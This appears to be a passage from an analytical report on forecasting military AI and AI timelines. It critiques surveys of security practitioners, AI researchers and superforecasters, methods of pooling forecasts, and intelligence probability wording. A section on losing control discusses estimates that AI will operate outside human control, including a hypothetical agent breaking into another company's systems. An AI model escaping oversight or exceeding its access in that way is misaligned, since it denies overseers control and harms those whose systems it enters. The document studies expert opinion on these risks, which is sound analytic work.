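Two more respondents gave their years in exactly the reverse order, so the team swapped their P10 and P90. Someone who enters 2028 as the P90 and 2050 as the P10 may mean that there is a 90 per cent chance the event will not have happened by 2028, and a 10 per cent chance it will not have happened by 2050.

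Together, these 19 people are about one in six respondents, and 93 per cent of all respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. More people probably misunderstood, because checking the order of the years can't catch a mistake that leaves them in order. Suppose the respondent in the appendix's example took P90 to mean the latest date worth considering, and really saw a 99 per cent chance that the capability would arrive by 2050. The late half of the curve would then have a standard deviation of 7.7 years instead of 14, and the real P90 would be about 2042.

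The middle year is harder to misunderstand, since most people will enter their best guess whatever they think the other two mean. The respondents' P50s are therefore more trustworthy than the width of their ranges. On Metaculus, forecasters can't make this mistake because they shape a curve and the site calculates the percentiles. A survey could reject years entered in the wrong order, but some people would then rearrange the numbers without understanding them. It would be better to repeat each answer in words, such as "You see a one in ten chance that this happens after 2050", and ask whether that is right.

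### Two camps on losing control

IST also asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33 per cent and the middle half ran from 15 to 75 per cent, with answers clustered at both ends. Eleven invented answers with the same median and quartiles show the problem:

5, 10, 15, 15, 20, **33**, 70, 75, 75, 80, 90

Only one person in this group believes anything close to the median of 33 per cent. Five think control will probably hold, and five think AI will probably escape it. The median is unstable because so few answers lie near it. If only the person in the middle switched, from 33 to 60, the median would jump to 60, while the average would rise only from 44 to 47.

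The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and the press did not always summarise these answers correctly. IST wrote in its press release that "33% expected that scenario", which misreports a median probability as a share of respondents. The quartiles show that at least a quarter of respondents gave 75 per cent or more and at most half gave more than 33 per cent, so between a quarter and a half thought a loss of control more likely than not. At the launch event, the lead author called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although at least half of them had given it a chance of one in three or less (quoted in Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*,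 is accurate, but it groups people who said 10 per cent with people who said 90 per cent.

The two camps may have had different events in mind. Some respondents worried that people would gradually hand decisions to AI until nobody oversaw those decisions, which is easier to imagine happening within ten years than an AI system resisting being switched off. The press release describes the event as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". An agent that breaks into another company's systems has arguably escaped control for a while, but it wouldn't meet that description if its developer could still stop it.

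Another much-quoted result is based on only part of the sample. IST announced that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe, defined as more than 10 million deaths before 2050, at or above the highest level they would accept. That majority was about 34 people, which is 61 per cent of the 56 who gave definite answers to both questions but less than a third of all respondents. About nine of the 34 chose the same probability band for the risk and for their limit, so their risk estimates could be slightly below their limits.

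### Rankings and red lines, but no dates for weapons

All respondents completed the warfare section, in which IST asked about risks, opportunities and "red lines", meaning uses of AI they would rule out.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command systems | 89% |
| No autonomous military action that could escalate a conflict between states | 70% |
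| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

A respondent's support for a red line does not show when they expect the capability to arrive. One respondent may want to rule out lethal autonomy because such weapons seem a year away, and another because they think the weapons would be wrong whenever they arrived.

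The ranking of risks has the same limit. The top-ranked risk was AI that speeds up military decisions beyond commanders' control, followed by fully autonomous lethal systems. IST gave three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, then averaged the points across all respondents. A risk that 40 per cent of people rank first and everyone else leaves out of their top three scores 1.2, the same as one that 60 per cent rank second and everyone else leaves out. The score also doesn't show whether people ranked a risk highly because they thought it likely, imminent or severe.

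It would be a mistake to use the 2032 date for human-level AI instead, because it is neither the earliest nor the latest plausible date for fielding autonomous weapons. Such weapons don't need human-level AI, since Harpy has long been able to hunt radars with a stored list of signals. Human-level AI could speed up their development, but an army would still have to buy, test and authorise them before they entered service.

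The red lines are weak evidence about policy. If officials shared the majority's view of lethal autonomy, the yearly chance that the United States fields such weapons would be lower than the technology alone would suggest. But 56 per cent is a narrow majority of a non-random sample, and President Trump's order to revise Directive 3000.09 suggested that fielding was more likely.

The closest thing to a date for a weapon comes from an optional section on chemical and biological threats, which 25 people answered. A third said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone develops biological weapons, and 37 per cent expected it to do so within two or three years. These answers concern risk and don't predict when such a weapon will exist. A speaker whom Mauro quotes misreported the result by adding the two groups together and saying that 70 per cent thought AI was already increasing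 the risk.

### Workforce, data and procurement

IST asked respondents open questions about what would help or hinder the US armed forces in adopting AI. The most common theme was that the armed forces need people who understand what AI can and cannot do, and that the government has too few of them. One respondent expected the military with "the highest learning rate" to beat its rivals even if its AI was slightly worse.

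Other respondents considered data the main technical obstacle, ahead of computing power or talent. Military data is stored in separate systems that often can't exchange it, and secrecy rules restrict who may combine it. A targeting model that works well in a demonstration may therefore never receive the information it needs in the field.

Roughly a quarter of the answers about obstacles cited slow and outdated procurement. Many also cited a culture with almost no tolerance for failed programmes, which discourages officials from running the experiments that would show what works. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues connect such delays to what defence specialists call the "valley of death", the gap between a promising prototype and a system in service. This gap has delayed earlier technologies from cloud computing to drone swarms.

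The authors call data the binding technical constraint and bureaucracy the binding constraint on adoption. But a constraint is binding only if relaxing it would bring the date forward, which depends on how the delays combine. Suppose training staff takes two years, buying the system takes three and connecting the data takes four. If each step has to wait for the one before it, the total is nine years, and saving a year on any step brings fielding forward by a year. If all three can proceed at once, the total is four years, and faster procurement alone doesn't change the date. The survey answers don't show which case is closer to reality, so a forecaster can't use them to work out how many years to add.

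Respondents also disagreed about whether institutions are the main problem. Several thought the models were not ready, and one wrote that they "fail drastically" in national security settings. Independent tests could settle much of this disagreement, but respondents said the government lacks the means to run them. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, treated this as a key finding, since officials can't check AI companies' claims about their products before building them into military systems.

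A lack of testing could delay fielding, because a cautious commander may refuse an unchecked system, or hasten it, because an impatient ministry may buy the system anyway. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A government that believes this can skip some of the steps that respondents expect to take years. Institutional obstacles are therefore weaker grounds for forecasting a late date than physical ones, such as the heat that wore out the railgun's barrels.

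## Surveys of AI researchers and superforecasters

Forecasts of military AI often take their dates from surveys about AI in general. For example, Sarma and colleagues, advising US security policymakers in 2026, quoted 2047 as AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task. The practitioners IST surveyed in 2026 gave a median of 2032 for human-level AI, while a panel of AI experts gave 2050 that spring. Such dates depend heavily on who answers, how the question is worded and how analysts combine the answers.

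### The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run three surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 738 researchers answered in summer 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation.

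| Date with an even chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines better at every job | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for AI to do every task moved one year earlier, while the date for it to do every job moved 28 years later. Over the next 14 months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every job moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but authors from the new venues held similar views to the rest, so the larger pool does not explain the change.

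Dates for particular abilities moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or fixing a security flaw. Their dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Of the 18 tasks that date back to the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. A planner interested in one military capability therefore can't assume that its date moved 13 years just because the date for AI being able to do every task did.

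The published band around the 2023 curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average view. It is narrower than the 2022 band because more people answered, although the researchers were no closer to agreement.

### A year or a probability, a task or a job

Grace and colleagues split their respondents at random. Half estimated how many years it would take for the event to have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of having happened. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the date by which machines had an even chance of being able to do every task was 17 years away for those who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. Because the split was random, the wording must have caused most of this difference.

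*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same effect in the raw answers. The median respondent who gave years put a 50 per cent chance at 20 years away, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put a 30 per cent chance at 20 years and a 50 per cent chance at 40. Asking for a year may suggest that the event is bound to happen, but the surveys did not test this explanation.

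Military forecasts use both forms. IST asked practitioners for years, while Foretell asked its crowd for the chance of an acknowledged drone attack within a year. If the effect carries over, asking for years will make a weapon seem closer than asking for probabilities, even if respondents' beliefs are the same.

The 69-year gap between the 2023 dates for tasks and jobs is harder to justify. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. They note that only the tasks question assumed that science would continue without major disruption. Before the jobs question, respondents also had to estimate when four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and these questions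 may have reminded them of obstacles.

Grace and colleagues gave the same instruction in both questions: "Think feasibility, not adoption." The 69-year gap between the two dates is therefore not an estimate of the delay between inventing a system and using it, although Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Adding any part of the 69 years to a forecast of when a weapon will enter service would be a mistake.

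Readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both that date and the one for jobs.

### Fitted curves and pooling

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with a long right tail, to the three points each respondent gave. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three points. In one of the worst cases, a respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave more than 99.9 per cent, which nearly eliminated the respondent's 10 per cent chance of a longer wait.

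Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three answers exactly, and the pooled forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. Other standard curves also made little difference. This finding runs against his interest, since he developed the flexible curves and keeps their details proprietary. The far tail of one person's forecast can still depend heavily on the curve, as it did for the respondent in the practitioners' survey whose 99th percentile moved by 36 years.

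How the answers are pooled matters much more. Averaging the respondents' years doesn't work here, because a few people entered enormous numbers. For the automation of all jobs, the median answer for the even-chance date was 70 years away, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities instead. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year and combined the answers about tasks and jobs with equal weight. His recalculation of the original jobs forecast has a median of 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

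| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, probabilities averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every job, probabilities averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and jobs together, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined forecast has 55 years between its 20 and 80 per cent dates, compared with 79 years for tasks alone and 792 for jobs alone. It is the narrowest even though it mixes two sets of answers that lie decades apart. The range narrows because the forecast uses the median, which ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. The experts' answers were no closer together. A quarter of the experts gave less than a 1 per cent chance of automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60 per cent. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

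He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to very confident answers. If one expert puts the chance of an event at 10 per cent and another at 1 per cent, the ordinary average is 5.5 per cent and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2 per cent. If the second expert says 0.1 per cent instead, the ordinary average falls only to about 5 per cent, but the geometric mean of odds gives 1 per cent. This would matter for rare military events, where the difference between a 1 per cent chance and a 0.1 per cent chance is important. The method failed on the survey data because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, and a single such answer forces the pooled probability to the same extreme.

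### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel that answers five or six new questions about AI each month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts took part in at least one of the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute pays experts $2,000 a year plus prizes for accuracy, whereas participants in most earlier surveys had no financial incentive to be accurate.

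Some kinds of expert were more likely to take part than others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with using resources to improve the world, made up 14 per cent of those invited but 28 per cent of respondents. The institute counted anyone working on AI safety or catastrophic risk as having such ties. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18 per cent of those invited but only 8 per cent of respondents. Reweighting the responses to match the mix of people invited barely changed the results, although it cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded.

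Profession explains little of the disagreement. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) compares the four types of expert in pairs on each suitable question. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8 per cent) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. A defence ministry would therefore probably get similar forecasts from economists and computer scientists.

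The Forecasting Research Institute also repeats questions to see whether people change their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, panel members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The institute reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These figures include only people who answered both times, so newcomers cannot have caused the rise, as they could have on Metaculus' slaughterbots question. Most participants changed their rating by a point or less, while 15 per cent raised it by more than a point and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a point.

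### Doubt within experts and disagreement between them

On many questions, panel members give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. They then split the variance of the result (the average squared distance from the mean) into one part that comes from each expert's own uncertainty and another that comes from differences between the experts' central forecasts.

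Experts A and B from the first section show how the split works. A's forecast has a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and B's has a mean of 2040 and a standard deviation of 3 years. To draw a date T from their pooled forecast, one can toss a coin to choose an expert and then draw T from that expert's curve. Let m be the chosen expert's mean and M the overall mean, which is 2035. Then

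T − M = (T − m) + (m − M)

Squaring both sides and averaging over many draws gives

average of (T − M)² = average of (T − m)² + average of (m − M)²

Squaring also produces the term 2(T − m)(m − M), but this averages to zero because each expert's dates are centred on that expert's mean.

The variance from the experts' own doubt is the average of 1.5² and 3², or 5.6. Each expert's mean is five years from 2035, so the variance from their disagreement is 5², or 25. Doubt accounts for 18 per cent of the total variance of 30.6, and disagreement for 82 per cent. The two parts would be equal if the means were 4.7 years apart instead of ten.

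Across all the panel's questions of this type, 49 per cent of the variance comes from each expert's own uncertainty and 51 per cent from disagreement between experts. The balance varies by subject and period. In forecasts of the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, the experts' own uncertainty made up 65 per cent of the variance for 2025 and 53 per cent for 2030.

If all the experts agreed on one central forecast but each remained as uncertain as before, the variance would fall by 51 per cent. The range would narrow by less than half, because the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, would fall by only 30 per cent. The 49 and 51 per cent figures also come mostly from questions about quantities with natural limits, such as work hours or test scores. A weapon's arrival date has no such limit, so a few forecasters who expect it centuries from now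 could account for most of the variance.

### The result that the institute had to correct

In its first report, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened, not how likely the scenario was.

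*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, shows why a forecaster's probability of rapid progress can differ from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 16 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.16 × 90 + 0.84 × 10, or about 23 per cent. Another forecaster could be certain that progress will not be rapid and still answer 23 per cent, because they expect that share of the panel to judge it wrongly.

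The institute changed the wording after the criticism, and its launch article now states that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it does not correct the answers of respondents who misread the question. At least one, a superforecaster, said he had done so, and others may have too, since the scenario descriptions were more than three pages long.

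Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, replied that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this and did not dispute the rest of the report. The institute had a good reason to ask indirectly, because it can count the panel's votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, while people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". titotal suggests asking for both the probability and the expected vote, so that the institute can still score the forecasts and also learn what experts believe.

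*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) also objects that even the slowest scenario was extremely ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Experts who expected less than this had no scenario to choose, so the answers may overstate the panel's confidence in progress.

### 2050 from the panel, 2032 from the practitioners

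In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence. IST surveyed practitioners about human-level AI at almost the same time, so news that came out between the two surveys can explain little of the 18-year gap between their medians.

| | Expert panel | Security practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of survey | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | 30 April to 15 July 2026 |
| Required ability | Outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains |
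| Other requirements | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | None reported |
| Condition | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | None reported |
| Median | 2050 (superforecasters 2047) | 2032 |

The real gap is larger than 18 years because the experts' median date of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, assumes that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Someone who held all these median views would put the overall chance by 2050 at 40 per cent (0.8 × 50 per cent) and would expect it to reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

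The panel's definition probably accounts for part of the gap. It excludes an AI system that outperforms most professionals but fails in a single occupation, and one that costs ten times as much as a person. It also excludes secret systems, since customers must be able to buy the system. The panel's date is therefore a poor guide for a defence planner worried about what a rival might build in secret. The practitioners had to decide for themselves what "human-level" means, and some may have set a much lower bar. But anyone who took "all domains" literally might have included physical work, which the panel's definition leaves out, and so set a higher one.

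Who is surveyed can affect a forecast as much as how the event is defined. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people whom the AI Digest, a website about AI, recruited around the end of 2024, mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people to exist by 2030, whereas AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had given 2047 for the same event. News from the intervening year may explain some of the change, but the volunteers were also unusually worried about AI, and people worried about AI tend to follow AI newsletters. The practitioners' survey probably has a similar bias, as its authors acknowledge.

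The panel's experts also spent more time on each question than the practitioners did. In the panel's first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on five or six questions, or about eight minutes on each, while the practitioners spent well under a minute on each of theirs.

These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from differences in definitions, samples or effort. The simplest test would be to give each group the other's question. If the practitioners still answered 2032 under the panel's definition, the difference in definitions would explain little of the gap.

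### Expected harm from AI

The panel also estimated the probability that an accident or attack involving AI will cause at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

Assuming the event happens by 2050, experts and superforecasters both put the median date at 2035, with a 25 per cent chance by 2031. Their forecasts give a 62 or 70 per cent chance that it happens by 2050, so the overall chance by 2035 is about half that, 31 or 35 per cent.

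These figures are hard to reconcile with Metaculus, where forecasters in 2026 gave a 75 per cent chance that slaughterbots will kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. A single such attack that killed 50 people would also count as an AI-driven harm event, so an AI-driven harm event must be at least as likely as an attack of that kind. The Metaculus forecasters may have been adding up deaths from several smaller attacks. If they were not, at least one of the two groups must be far from the true probability.

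Panel members most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The institute published this order without a probability for each cause, so it does not show how likely the panel thought a military disaster was. The order is an even weaker guide to the fielding of autonomous weapons, because an army could use them for years without killing 50 people in one event, and an AI-assisted system could cause such an event while a person approved every attack.

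### The record on AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On four of them, AI did much better than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

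| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but the four results are not independent, because faster-than-expected progress in language models affected all of them. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the full study, found that both were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public.

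Typical individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no better than extending the trend. The institute also found almost no relationship between short-term accuracy and beliefs about risks up to 2100, so recent scores would not settle whose long-range dates to trust.

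Progress in early 2026 was also fast compared with the panel's expectations. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. When the survey launched, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already most of the increase the panel had expected by the end of the year.

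Forecasters sometimes judge short-term progress well. The AI Digest's volunteers predicted that the best model would score 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7. They overestimated the best score on a programming test and underestimated it on a hacking test, where they expected 62 per cent and the best model reached 82. Epoch AI notes that forecasters who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did no better on these questions than those who expected it later. The volunteers were forecasting only a year ahead, so their success does not show that they could have predicted in 2022 when models would reach these scores.

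### From AI progress to weapons in service

Forecasters have underestimated AI before, but moving every date in a weapons forecast earlier to correct for this could be a mistake. The tournament's participants were too pessimistic about software but too optimistic about building equipment on a large scale, as their answers on climate technology show. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

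That pattern fits the history of weapons forecasts. Kott and Perconti found that their accuracy differed greatly between information technology and other technologies. However, carbon capture and hydrogen are only two examples, and a cheap drone is much easier to mass-produce than a chemical plant.

Adoption can also be faster than forecasters expect. The AI Digest's volunteers predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of 16 billion dollars at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 30.4 billion. Commercial revenue is weak evidence of how quickly armies will adopt AI, because a military unit has to wait for security approval and testing, while many customers can start using a chatbot the day they pay for it. But it is evidence against assuming that institutions always slow a technology down.

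How much an error in an AI forecast affects the forecast for a weapon depends on what is delaying the weapon. Suppose an army expects to field a weapon in 2033, because it expects the targeting software to be ready that year and the purchasing programme, which runs at the same time, to finish in 2032. If the software arrives in 2028 instead, the army must still wait until 2032 for the purchasing programme to finish, so a five-year error about the software causes only a one-year error about the weapon.

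Faster progress in advanced AI might hardly change the date for simple autonomous drones like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia. A system that plans a campaign or advises a commander across a whole theatre of war needs much more capable software, so there is a better case for moving its forecast date earlier when AI researchers turn out to have been too cautious.

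## How officials receive and use uncertain dates

Officials who plan for new weapons often learn about them from intelligence reports, which usually express probability with a word such as "likely". In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the rules for choosing the word. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

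### Likelihood and confidence in Directive 203

Analysts who state a likelihood must use one of two sets of seven terms. The table applies these terms to the 2025 forecast of when a G-20 country will field fully autonomous weapons. The last column gives the deadlines for which each term would be correct, assuming a constant yearly rate between the forecast's published dates.

| Terms | Probability | Correct for deadlines |
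|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | until mid-2026 |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | mid-2026 to mid-2028 |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | mid-2028 to November 2030 |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | November 2030 to April 2032 |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | April 2032 to late 2039 |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | late 2039 to at least 2050 |
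| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | none before 2050 |

An analyst could correctly describe such weapons as "likely" by either mid-2032 or mid-2039, although the forecast probability is 56 per cent for the first date and 79 per cent for the second. "Unlikely" covers a range of deadlines more than two years long, over which the probability more than doubles.

Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgement, which is based on its logic, the quantity and quality of its sources, and how well they understand the topic. ODNI's directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence.

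People confuse probability with confidence partly because "I am confident that they will attack" means, in everyday English, that an attack is likely. They also confuse them because the same evidence affects both. An analyst with one unreliable source should have less confidence, and should usually also move a probability of 95 per cent closer to 50. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) write in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define "confidence".

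One workable definition of confidence in an estimate is how little the estimate would change if new evidence arrived. Suppose two analysts both give autonomous weapons a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, but one has examined dozens of captured drones and the other has read a single news story. Examining another captured drone would barely change the first analyst's estimate but might double the second's.

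A wide range of dates doesn't imply low confidence, because even a forecaster with excellent evidence that the yearly chance of arrival is constant would give a wide range.

### A new type of warfare, "highly likely (71-85%)" by 2035

The US Defense Department hosts *Techno Warfare 2035* (Carlson, Arvelo and colleagues, 2023), a student project by five officers at the Army War College. An intelligence official at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command had asked them what "intelligentized warfare", China's concept of war with AI and other new technologies, would look like in 2035. They answered that it was "highly likely (71-85%)" to evolve into "Techno-sentient warfare" by then. The paper carries a disclaimer that their views are not necessarily official policy.

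The range of 71 to 85 per cent could mean at least three things. The officers may have had one probability in mind, such as 75 per cent, which falls in this band of the scale. They may have been unsure of the probability itself, or the range may show the spread of opinion within the team. The first reading fits best, because the same range follows "highly likely" throughout, including in a forecast about gene-edited soldiers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, discuss dropping the words and giving only a numerical range, which could then unambiguously represent the analyst's own uncertainty.

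The bands also differ from those in Directive 203. "Highly likely", used for 71 to 85 per cent, isn't on the official scale, and its range overlaps both "likely" and "very likely". Carlson and colleagues use "almost certain" for 86 to 99 per cent, which allows up to a 14 per cent chance of being wrong, while ODNI's band allows up to 5 per cent. An official who reads both kinds of document could easily apply the wrong scale. The officers rate their confidence as moderate because the questions were complex and they had little time.

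The central claim can't be checked as it stands. Carlson and colleagues define the new warfare as a fusion of space, cyber and influence operations that leads to "partially automated warfare". On the evidence from Ukraine, a grader could say that this had arrived before 2035, but a stricter one could disagree because the definition also includes quantum computing. The officers also consider it highly likely that advanced nations will be "in a crucial transition period" in 2035, a claim that would be hard to refute whatever happened.

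A grader could check a version such as "By the end of 2035, at least two governments will have confirmed using in combat a swarm of ten or more drones that divided targets among themselves." Even then, one outcome would be little evidence of whether a probability of 71 to 85 per cent was right.

### How readers interpret the words

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the probability terms in Directive 203 on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australians. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest, best and highest probability the writer might have meant. The team randomly assigned people to see the words alone or with a link to the official table, a box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the words, or numbers in brackets.

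The team measured agreement by dividing the overlap between a reader's range and the official range by the total span of the two. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 60 to 90 per cent, the overlap with the official range of 55 to 80 is 20 points and the total span is 35, so agreement is 57 per cent.

| Format | Average agreement | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
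| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Mouse-over box | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The table helped little because fewer than half the people who could open it did so, and those who did used it for an average of only two of the eight sentences. Readers also disagreed more about negative terms than positive ones. Their best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely".

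This measure penalises readers who give narrow answers. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 70 per cent is within the official range but scores only 40 per cent. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data with a measure that avoids this problem. They found higher agreement in every format, though numbers in brackets still did better. They also describe an experiment on NATO's scale with 1,202 people, in which numerical ranges, with or without a verbal term beside them, worked significantly better than words alone.

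Better-chosen probability bands could help too. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from how people use probability terms. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones of the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence.

Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found that people who want to persuade use imprecise language strategically. In one of their two experiments, they had researchers report results to government policymakers. An official who reads that a rival's weapon is "probable" can reasonably ask the writer for a number.

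### Trust in a number with a range

Analysts may fear that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, others also saw a numerical range, and the rest saw a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

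On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.5 when no uncertainty was given, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The difference between 4.5 and 4.3 was not statistically significant. Taken together, though, the four online experiments showed that a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the figure and had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced it. Verbal hedges reduced both kinds of trust more. In a second experiment, doubling the width of the range did not significantly change trust.

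The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the estimate of 3.9% noticed the extra uncertainty but did not trust the figure or the statisticians any less.

These were measured facts about the present, and the readers were not officials choosing a defence budget. An eight-year range for a weapon's arrival may provoke a stronger reaction than a range of 0.4 percentage points for unemployment. Still, the results weaken the general assumption that an honest range destroys trust, and they suggest that "2029 to 2037" is less likely to damage trust than "the date is uncertain".

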